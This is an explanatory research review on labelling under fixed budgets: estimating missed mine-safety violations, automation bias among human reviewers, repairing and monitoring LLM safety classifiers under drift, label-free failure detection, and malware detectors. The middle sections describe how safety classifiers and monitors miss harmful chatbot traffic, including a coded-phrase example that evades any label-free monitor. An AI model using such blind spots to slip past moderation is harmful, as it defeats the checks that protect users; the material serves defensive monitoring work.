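The number of false alarms is uncertain too. Wu and colleagues list seven incorrect identifications, including cases where the model could not distinguish a vehicle moving slowly with its door open from a stationary one. There were also seven violations that only the inspectors found, and these may be the same events. If so, the published results contain no count of the alarms that reviewers rejected.

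### Estimating what nobody noticed

Capture-recapture can estimate the empty cell. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked animals in a second. Software engineers have used it since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a "capture", according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The mine trial provides the three counts that, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method needs with two inspectors: the defects that only the first found, those that only the second found, and those that both found.

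The inspectors found 32 violations, and the system also found 25 of these, or 78%. If the system found the same share of all violations, its 89 are 78% of the total:

N = 89 × 32 / 25 ≈ 114

That leaves about 18 violations that nobody noticed. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of 113 violations. The standard error is about 8.5, so from chance alone the total could be anywhere from the 96 already found to about 130. On this estimate, the system missed 22% of violations and the inspectors missed 72%.

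The method assumes that the two observers are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to catch a violation the first caught than one the first missed. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that real data often violate this assumption. There is clear reason to doubt it in the mine, because the inspectors and the system watched the same video. Wu and colleagues trace the model's test errors to bad light, glare, obstructions and distance, which also make violations harder for a person to see. Other violations are easy to detect, and in the trial the system correctly identified all 18 cases of phone use and all 12 missing helmets.

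Suppose there are 100 easy violations and 100 hard ones. The system finds 90 of the easy and 20 of the hard, while inspectors find 40 and 5. Even if the system and the inspectors detect violations independently within each group, about 37 violations will be found by both, and the formula gives an estimated total of 110 × 45 / 37, or about 134. This is about a third below the true total of 200.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) expresses this kind of dependence as an odds ratio, which is 1 if two lists are independent and higher if they tend to catch the same things. For the mine, the number of unnoticed violations is the odds ratio times 64 × 7 / 25:

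| Odds ratio | Unnoticed violations | Total | System's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 105 | 15% |
| 1 (independent) | 18 | 114 | 22% |
| 2 | 36 | 132 | 33% |
| 5 | 90 | 186 | 52% |
| 10 | 179 | 275 | 68% |

The trial's counts fit every row equally well. Shared video probably raises the odds ratio above 1, so 22% seems more likely to be too low than too high.

The unwatched nights are less of a problem than they seem. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) gives as one of the standard assumptions that at least one of the lists must include every item with the same probability. The inspectors' list does not meet this assumption, but the system's list could if the system works equally well at all hours, which is plausible underground.

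The lists must also contain no false entries. In ecology, errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that researchers count once and never catch again, which inflates the estimate. A false alarm that a reviewer wrongly confirms has the same effect. If 10 of the 64 finds made only by the system were false alarms, the estimated total would fall from 114 to 101.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged video would avoid the independence assumption, but violations are so rare that the sample would have to be large. The ten cameras recorded about 29,000 hours. If those hours contain 18 unnoticed violations, people would have to watch nearly 5,000 hours to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Watching only the segments in which the first detector found a person would save most of this time, but would leave out anyone the detector missed. Another option is to repeat the capture-recapture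 estimate with an observer who has different evidence, such as a supervisor on the mine floor.

### Whether reviewers judge for themselves

Each of the system's 89 detections counts as a violation because a human reviewer agreed with the system. Such agreement can reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often their reviewers confirmed a wrong answer. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which describes a system for labelling eye images, calls this the false-confirmation rate and does not measure it either, leaving it to future work.

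In an experiment on a similar task, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct (*Bias in the Loop*). People caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could see only by applying the definitions in the instructions. This last result is worrying for the mine, where every label depends on the meaning of a safety rule.

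Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy differed little. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. The mine's reviewers may face a similar imbalance if confirming an answer takes one click and rejecting it means searching through 35 rules. But everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how people would have done without them.

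Experts are susceptible to wrong advice too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. Of the 560 judgements, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right after good advice. The AI still reduced the average error of the estimates. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

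A ten-second limit did not make such reversals more common, but it raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points. A reviewer watching ten live cameras is likely to also be short of time.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks possible aneurysms. Where the AI had marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers rated it as certainly normal 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. But the study had only three readers at each level of experience, and an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes that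 experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Reviewers shown a list of three answers may settle on the first without giving the others enough thought. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar format. On questions where a language model had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The participants were not specialists,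 and the questions were mostly text, but the mine could easily guard against this by shuffling the order of its three answers.

Biased labels also distort the measurement of the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Scoring the model against these labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories. If the mine's later test labels came from reviewers who had seen the system's answers, the same bias could explain part of the rise to 77.21%.

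Adding reviewers would not solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion, because a method such as Dawid–Skene would give them high accuracy scores for agreeing on the same wrong label.

### Labelling before seeing the machine's answer

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers label a clip before they see the machine's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The table shows their accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree on.

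| | AI's answer shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The differences are small and could be due to chance. If they are real, labelling before seeing the AI's answer gives better labels only when the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. At the mine model's 77% accuracy, showing reviewers its answer first would give slightly more accurate labels overall (88.2% compared with 87.6%).

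For retraining, though, the second row of the table matters more than overall accuracy, because a reviewer's job is to catch the model's errors. The model is least reliable on the high-entropy clips that inspectors chose for the mine's training rounds, so labelling those clips first can help the most.

The radiologists who answered first rarely used the AI's advice afterwards. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. Blind labelling thus protects people from bad advice, but it can also leave good advice unused. A sensible compromise is to send each disagreement to a second person, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the machine. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar check, in which annotators saw a model's labels for difficult images mixed in random order with labels from other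 sources, with the sources hidden. For about half of the images, they accepted the model's label, alone or alongside an earlier human one. Hiding the source keeps reviewers from deferring to the machine, though a plausible wrong label can still mislead them.

Estimates of the extra time vary. In the veterinary study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of lung scans. Reading first and then checking the AI's marks added about 78 seconds per case, while seeing the marks from the start saved about 11, but neither result was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues' readers took 179 seconds without the AI and 136 with it.

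If blind labelling added 43 seconds per clip, a round of 500 samples would take six extra hours, and all four rounds would take 24. Three frames from a camera are probably much quicker to judge than a brain scan, so the actual increase should be smaller. The extra time seems worth spending to get training labels that don't depend on the model. Live alarms are different because a worker may be in danger, and a delay could matter more than an occasional false confirmation.

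Even when the system's answer is hidden, reviewers will expect to see a violation if the system flagged every clip they receive. Mixing in unflagged clips would weaken that expectation and might reveal some violations the system missed, which the usual selective labelling leaves out. A review of thyroid imaging, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommends recording the reader's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that hospitals can count how often readers change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. The mine could also measure false confirmation directly by showing reviewers clips with known answers and deliberately wrong suggestions. If they rejected all 60 such suggestions in a test, the false-confirmation rate on clips of that kind would probably be below 5%.

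## Repairing a language-model safety classifier on a fixed label budget

Companies that run chatbots often check the output with a safety classifier. It reads each user's message and the chatbot's reply and marks the pair safe or unsafe, and the application blocks unsafe pairs. The classifier learned a general idea of harmful content in training, which may differ from the company's rules. Its inputs also drift as users bring new topics and find new ways around the rules. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) propose a method that corrects the classifier's verdicts and requests new labels only after an automatic alarm. The method stops when a repair passes a test or when it has used a fixed number of labels, whereas the engineers at the mine added 500 corrected samples in every round.

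### A probe for each verdict

The classifiers in the study (Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver) are language models fine-tuned for moderation. Such a model computes thousands of internal values as it processes a pair. Some of these values carry information from its earlier training on general text, even if they don't affect its verdict. A probe is a small model that takes these values as input. Here, the probe is a logistic regression trained on pairs labelled under the company's policy to estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict is correct. If the estimate is below one half, the system reverses the verdict.

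The method uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because the signs that the classifier has missed a violation differ from the signs that it has blocked harmless text. In all 60 comparisons, two probes gave better agreement with the policy than one.

On WildGuardMix, a collection of conversations, the probes for Llama-Guard-3 caught 35% of the unsafe pairs that the classifier had passed. Over-blocking, the share of safe pairs that the system blocks, fell from 4.1% to 2.6%. The results varied widely. For Beaver on another collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, the probes caught 81% of the missed unsafe pairs, but over-blocking rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal values. When the probes for Llama-Guard-3 received only the classifier's final score, they caught 10% of the missed unsafe pairs on WildGuardMix.

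### From low estimates to an audit

The probes' estimates also serve as an alarm that needs no new labels. For each kind of verdict, the monitor counts how often the estimate falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95. The first 2,000 pairs, which contain no drift, set the normal rate for each count. A cumulative sum test (CUSUM) then looks for a lasting increase. If r₀ is the normal rate and r₁ a higher rate that the test should detect, a running total S changes with each pair:

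low estimate: S ← max(0, S + log(r₁/r₀))

any other estimate: S ← max(0, S + log((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)))

With r₀ at 5% and r₁ at 10%, a low estimate adds 0.69 to the total and any other estimate subtracts 0.054. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once more than about 7% of the estimates are low, the total tends to climb until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm.

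The alarm triggers an audit. The oracle labels 300 new pairs, which contain the same mix of old and new material as the traffic at the time of the alarm. The system uses some of these labels to refit the probes and the rest to recalibrate the probes' probabilities. The oracle also labels a separate set of 300 pairs, the gate block, which the system uses only for testing.

The system accepts the new probes if recall (the share of unsafe pairs it blocks) is at most five percentage points below its pre-drift level and over-blocking is at most five points above its own. If the probes fail, the oracle labels another 300 pairs for the repair, up to a total of 1,200. After a fourth failure, the system escalates the case to engineers, who have to fine-tune the classifier itself. A repair that works at the first attempt therefore uses 600 labels, and one that fails all four times uses 1,500.

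### One hundred simulated episodes

Sandoval and Topcu tested this procedure on Llama-Guard-3 with conversations from WildGuardMix. They trained the probes without ten categories of content, such as fraud and disinformation. Each episode began with ordinary traffic and then mixed in one of these categories, whose share rose steadily towards 30% over 19,000 pairs. They ran ten random repetitions for each category, for a total of 100 episodes.

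| | At most four audits | No cap on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 79 | 87 |
| Not repaired | 21 | 13 |
| Most labels available for repair | 1,200 | 1,817–3,720 where repair failed |

With the cap, 64 of the 79 repairs worked at the first audit, and the average cost was 870 labels per episode. The 21 failures used about 36% of all the labels.

Removing the cap helped less than it appears from the totals. Seven of the 87 repairs needed between 1,500 and 3,600 labels. Of the 21 earlier failures, 11 now passed, but five of those 11 did so with no more labels than the original budget allowed, because the audit had drawn different pairs. Three of the earlier successes now failed. In the 13 episodes that never passed, the median change in recall between the first 300 labels and the last available label was zero.

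Much of this variation comes from the small test. One gate block contained only 47 unsafe pairs, so each pair was worth 2.1 points of recall, and the tolerance was five points. In that episode, the system's recall before the drift was 81%. If its true recall had stayed there, it would have failed such a block about one time in six. If its true recall had fallen by ten points, it would have passed about one time in four.

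The researchers carried out the fine-tuning in only one case, after thirteen audits had used all 3,720 available labels without a pass. Fine-tuning on 480 of those labels raised the classifier's own recall from 76.3% to 82.5%, but it also raised over-blocking from 4.7% to 7.5%. Adding new probes lowered over-blocking to about 3.3% and recall to 79.2%. However, the original classifier with refitted probes also passed on a larger test of 2,820 pairs, with a recall of 78.4%, so a bigger test might have made the fine-tuning unnecessary.

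Many "repaired" episodes also showed little or no gain in recall. The new probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, the same recall in 27, and lower recall in eight. The median gain was 1.4 points, and over-blocking never rose by as much as one point. In the repaired episodes, the old probes already had a median recall of 79.2% on the gate block, while the pass mark in the fine-tuned episode was 76.05%. If the other pass marks were similar, many episodes would have passed without repair. A team with a budget of 1,500 labels would probably do better to spend more of them on the gate block and fewer on repeated refitting.

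### Standard monitors and repeated drift

In a separate test of the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu compared their monitor with two standard ones, Score-KS and ATC. Score-KS uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure the largest gap between the distribution of the classifier's recent scores and that of its scores from the drift-free period. ATC counts the inputs on which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

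| Monitor | Drifting streams detected, out of 100 | Median share of new content at the alarm | False alarms on 90 drift-free streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe estimates | 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Score-KS | 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC | – | – | 90 |

ATC raised an alarm on every stream, so its alarms were uninformative. The share of inputs it counted as low-confidence was 6.1% during calibration and 7.3% in later drift-free traffic, and its alarm threshold did not allow for this difference.

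Score-KS looks like the better alarm here because it raised no false alarms, and each false alarm uses at least 600 labels. It is slower, though. About 570 pairs from the new category would typically arrive before it went off, compared with about 420 for the probe-based alarm. A company that used score-KS would still need the probes to make the repair.

The probe-based alarm can also lose sensitivity over time, because after each repair the new mix of inputs becomes the monitor's reference. In five longer runs that introduced new categories one after another, the system made between zero and four repairs per run. Three runs ended in escalation. In the other two, the last category raised no alarm, and in one of these, earlier categories had by then grown to 54% of the reference mix. Without an alarm the system ran no audit, so it had no labels to show whether the classifier was missing violations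 in that category.

### Noticing deterioration through disagreement

The probes learn from labelled examples of the classifier's errors before they can raise an alarm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models instead. If many different models do well on the old data and also agree on the new inputs, the old data probably determines the right answers there. If they disagree, the deployed model's answers are less certain. The algorithm is called D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. In its ideal form it works as follows:

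1. It finds the set H of all models whose error on the old labelled data is below a set limit.
2. It draws a batch of old inputs and searches H for the model that disagrees most often with the deployed model f. It records this rate of disagreement and repeats the step many times.
3. It draws a batch of new inputs of the same size and makes the same search.
4. It raises an alarm if the new rate is higher than a share 1 − α of the recorded ones, which is 95% if α is 5%.

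An earlier method, Detectron, does such a search by training models to disagree with f on the new inputs while still agreeing with it on the training data. Each check requires the training data and a round of fine-tuning. D3M replaces the search with sampling. The last layer of its network produces a probability distribution over the class scores. For each batch, D3M draws 5,000 sets of predictions from this distribution and keeps the set that differs most from the network's usual predictions. It needs no training data after deployment, which matters if the data are patients' records.

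Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sampled models would not belong to H, so the ideal algorithm's guarantees hold only approximately for D3M. The program also draws the prediction for each input separately, so its result seems to measure mainly how uncertain the network is about the batch. A network that is confidently wrong about new inputs might therefore not set off the alarm.

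Let ε_p be the highest rate at which any model in H disagrees with f on the old inputs, and ε_q the highest such rate on the new ones. Given enough training data, the ideal algorithm's false-alarm rate is at most about α. It detects a harmful change with high probability if ε_q exceeds ε_p and the batch is large enough. The required batch size grows with 1/(ε_q − ε_p)², so halving the difference quadruples it. If ε_q is no greater than ε_p, a harmful change can go undetected however large the batch is.

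These proofs cover two-class problems with noiseless labels, where the correct label for each input never changes. They define a harmful change by disagreement rather than by loss of accuracy. If f becomes less accurate while the labelling rule stays the same, and the models under consideration include that rule, then the rule is itself a model that does well on the old data and disagrees more with f on the new data.

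The reverse is harder to establish. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more disagreement means lower accuracy if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the error of f on the old data, and κ limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between f and the other model is such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and the condition can't hold unless κ is zero. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

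The hospital tests used GEMINI, a Canadian dataset with records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. A model used about 900 features to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its training data ended in 2017, and its accuracy barely fell in the half-yearly batches from 2018 to 2021, although the pandemic changed who was in hospital and how they were treated. D3M raised few false alarms on these batches compared with other methods.

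In the second test, the model learned from patients aged 18 to 52 and then received increasing shares of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% among the younger patients. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives. But the change was extreme, and a simple check of the patients' ages would also have revealed it. Deaths within 14 days are known after two weeks, so D3M would save little time here. It would be more useful where the outcome takes years or nobody records it.

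D3M needs fairly large batches to be reliable. On a heart disease dataset, it detected the deterioration in 69% of trials with 50 patients and 99% with 200. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the known deterioration with them, and counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on ordinary data was below 10%. A hospital can check the false-alarm rate in advance, but it has no examples of a future failure to tune detection on.

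### Identical inputs, different labels

No label-free method can detect every loss of accuracy. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests a day, and 100 of them ask for an advert for "party balloons". In June, these requests come from balloon shops. By July, the shops have stopped using the chatbot, and drug dealers who have adopted the phrase as a code are sending requests with exactly the same wording.

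| Requests | Number per day | Classifier's verdict | Correct label in June | Correct label in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Party balloons" | 100 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| All others | 900 | correct | no change | no change |
| Accuracy | | | 100% | 90% |

A label-free monitor can use only the inputs and what models compute from them, such as scores, probe estimates and disagreements. All of these are the same in both months, so the chance of an alarm is too. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of June's batches, it will detect the problem in 5% of July's. Receiving a million requests instead of a thousand would not help. But if people correctly labelled 29 random requests from July, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

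*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced ATC, proves the general result that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumed kind of change together leave a single possible labelling rule. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) names assumptions that can allow guarantees without labels. One is covariate shift (data drift without concept drift), which D3M's guarantees rely on. Another is label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Unlabelled data cannot confirm such an assumption.

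*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a mental health classifier deteriorated without any detectable change in its most important inputs. A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately. With realistic delays of months to years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

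### Language models as the oracle

In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, supplied the "true" labels by applying the written policy to each pair. It labelled all 28,130 pairs in the two collections, so a limit of 1,500 labels would hardly matter to a company that used the same oracle, though the limit is realistic if people do the labelling.

GPT-5-Nano agreed with the human labels on 91.9% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% of those in WildGuardMix. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.77 for WildGuardMix. It is lower for WildGuardMix because one class is much more common there, so chance alone would produce about 70% agreement. Sandoval and Topcu also compared the corrected classifiers with the human labels.

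| Classifier and collection | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano, before and after correction | Agreement with human labels, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
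| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% |

In the last two rows, the classifier already matched the human labels more often than GPT-5-Nano did, and correction reduced that agreement. WildGuard's 98.7% is inflated because it had been trained on most of these conversations, but Llama-Guard-3 had not. Some of the disagreement may come from the policy, under which even a promise to help with a harmful request is a violation. Still, a company should check that its oracle is more accurate than its classifier before using the oracle to correct it.

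Other recent measurements are similar or somewhat lower. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model matched human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts, and its most common error was to label harmless text as hate. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71 for a judge of undesirable chatbot behaviour, close to the agreement between its human annotators. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 for unsafe content, but from only 80 samples. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

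An oracle that tends to label harmless text as harmful can badly distort measured recall. If a gate block has 47 unsafe and 253 safe pairs, and the oracle mislabels 7% of each, it labels about 44 of the unsafe pairs and 18 of the safe ones "unsafe". A perfect classifier would block only 44 of those 62 pairs, so its measured recall would be 71%. Comparing this with an earlier figure from the same oracle removes much of the distortion, but only if the oracle's error rates and the share of unsafe pairs have stayed the same.

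Errors that the oracle shares with the classifier are harder to find. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 language models on true and false statements. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula for two remote agents extends to unequal error rates. With one method of reading the models' internal values, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If both error rates are 20%, this difference lowers the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. In the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the rate from 9.8%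 to 8.9% with this method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An oracle's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from another company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different type of automatic judge.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some errors that two models share, without labels, by asking both models about opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If each model accepts both statements, both have made an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check misses their errors because their answers are consistent. The check is also hard to apply to unsafe conversations, which have no obvious exact opposite.

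In Sandoval and Topcu's procedure, the same oracle labels both the audit and the gate block, so neither would reveal a new kind of violation that GPT-5-Nano and Llama-Guard-3 both miss. People could instead label a few hundred randomly chosen test pairs, and prediction-powered inference could combine their labels with the model's verdicts on a much larger test set.

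## Malware detection: scarce, late and hostile labels

When an Android malware detector starts to catch one kind of malicious app, its developers can change the code until the app gets through again. Labels are also scarce. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month and that an analyst can examine about 80 files a day. In 20 working days, one analyst could label 1,600 files, about half a percent of the month's new malicious apps alone.

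Researchers usually model the work as a monthly cycle:

1. New apps arrive, and the current detector scores each one.
2. A selection rule picks a fixed number of them, the month's label budget.
3. Analysts label these apps as malicious or harmless.
4. Engineers add them to the training data and retrain the detector, which then scores the next month's apps.

*DRMD* (2025) describes systems that instead quarantine doubtful apps until someone has inspected them. This protects users in the meantime, but it takes up the same analysts' time and delays harmless apps.

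### Choosing 50 apps out of 4,000

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on a year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months without retraining. They then looked for a better way to choose which apps analysts should label.

A common rule picks the apps on which the detector is least confident. This can fail on a new malware family, a group of malicious apps with similar behaviour, because a detector trained mostly on harmless apps may confidently classify the new family as harmless. Chen and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a network that turns each app into a point in space. Training pulls malicious apps of the same family as close together as possible. It keeps two harmless apps, or two malicious apps of different families, within a distance m, and pushes malicious and harmless apps at least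 2m apart.

To score a new app, the program finds its nearest neighbours among the labelled apps and assumes for the moment that the detector's answer is right. It then computes

score = (average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label) + (average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label) − λ log p

where d is the distance to a neighbour, p is the detector's probability for its answer, and λ is a weight. Suppose m is 0.5 and the detector answers "harmless". If the app has a harmless neighbour at a distance of 0.7 and a malicious one at 0.4, the two averages are 0.2 and 0.6. If the harmless neighbour is at 0.3 and the malicious one at 1.2, both are zero. Analysts receive the apps with the highest scores, which tend to lie between the two classes.

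Chen and colleagues tested budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month on two collections in which 10% of the apps were malicious. The table gives the share of malware missed by their method and by a linear classifier that selects the apps it is least confident about. That classifier was usually the best of the earlier methods.

| Labels per month | 2013–2018, earlier method | 2013–2018, Chen | 2020–2021, earlier method | 2020–2021, Chen |
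|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

The new method flagged about 0.3–0.5% of harmless apps. At the error rates measured on the older collection, a detector given 200 labels a month would miss about 38 malicious apps and wrongly flag about 17 harmless ones in a month with 4,000 apps, 400 of them malicious. On the newer collection, raising the number of labels from 50 to 200 a month did not change the share of malware missed.

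Most of the improvement seems to come from the encoder. On the older collection, the earlier method had an F1 of 88.5% with 200 labels. The new detector reached 91.5% when it selected apps by low confidence and 92.7% with the new score.

The choice of which apps to label can still matter a great deal in a month when detectors miss a lot of malware. In June 2014 both detectors missed every sample of Mecor, a ransomware family that made up 47% of the malware missed. The new rule selected some Mecor samples for labelling that month, and its detector's F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The earlier rule selected none for the rest of the year, and its detector's F1 stayed low.

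A simulated analyst immediately supplied each label the program requested, using antivirus results that would not have existed at the time. For the newer collection, Chen and colleagues also used only apps that either no antivirus engine or more than 15 had flagged. This excluded the doubtful apps in between, which a real analyst would find hardest to label. For both reasons, the error rates in the table are probably optimistic.

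### Twelve years of apps

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best one missed 1.7% of malware from the same period, 50.5% from 2016–2017 and 64.1% from 2018–2025.

CITADEL, a newer method from some of the same researchers, also learns from unlabelled apps. It represents an app as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages. It randomly flips about 1% of the features and runs the detector on the result. If the detector's confidence is at least 95%, the predicted class becomes a provisional label, or pseudo-label, for a copy of the app with about 5% of its features flipped. This trains the detector not to depend on any one feature, which a malware author could remove. Analysts label the apps that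 score highest on a combination of low confidence, closeness to the boundary between the classes and distance from any labelled app.

The next table gives average F1 with 400 labels a month. It includes both the results Chen and colleagues published and those the CITADEL researchers got when they ran the older method themselves.

| Collection | Chen, as published | Chen, rerun | CITADEL |
|---|---|---|---|
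| 2012–2018 | 93.5% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| 2019–2021 | 85.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| LAMDA, 2013–2025 | – | 43.0% | 77.7% |
| LAMDA apps with different features | – | 30.0% | 44.9% |

On the two older collections, CITADEL did no better than the figures Chen and colleagues originally published. It comes out ahead only against reruns of their method, one of which scored ten points below the original, possibly because the set-ups differed. CITADEL's advantage on LAMDA is much larger, but the table includes no published figure from outside the group for comparison. LAMDA's last years also contain few malicious apps (794 in 2024 and 23 in 2025), so the monthly scores for those years are unreliable.

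Even so, 50 new labels a month raised CITADEL's F1 on LAMDA to 70.9%, from 30.9% when it trained once and never updated. At 80 files a day, one analyst could supply those labels in less than a day. A company with a much larger stream of apps would need more labels. Labeling 1% of 300,000 apps a month would mean 3,000 labels, which would take nearly two full-time analysts.

In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) combined analysts' labels with pseudo-labels on Android and Windows files. They report that the best combinations needed up to 90% fewer human labels than full labelling, with comparable detection. Even a 90% reduction could leave analysts 150,000 of the 1.5 million Windows files to label, which is 1,875 days of work at 80 files a day.

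Analysts label the selected files first, and the detector retrains on them before it pseudo-labels the rest. This order matters because the detector has already learned something about the new malware when it assigns the pseudo-labels. An earlier system, DroidEvolver, used only its own pseudo-labels, and Chen and colleagues note that the wrong ones soon poisoned its training data. *ADAPT* (2025), which improves pseudo-labelling for malware, also acknowledges that human labels may eventually become necessary.

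### A vote among antivirus engines

The labels in most of these experiments come from VirusTotal, an online service that checks an uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines. It reports each engine's verdict and leaves users to combine the verdicts. The usual rule is to call a file malicious if at least t engines flag it. LAMDA, for example, labels a file malicious if four or more engines flag it and harmless if none do, and leaves out files with one to three flags.

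Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 93 papers that explained how they used verdicts from VirusTotal's antivirus engines. In 50 of them, a file counted as malicious if just one engine flagged it. To test such rules, the team had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal every day for more than a year.

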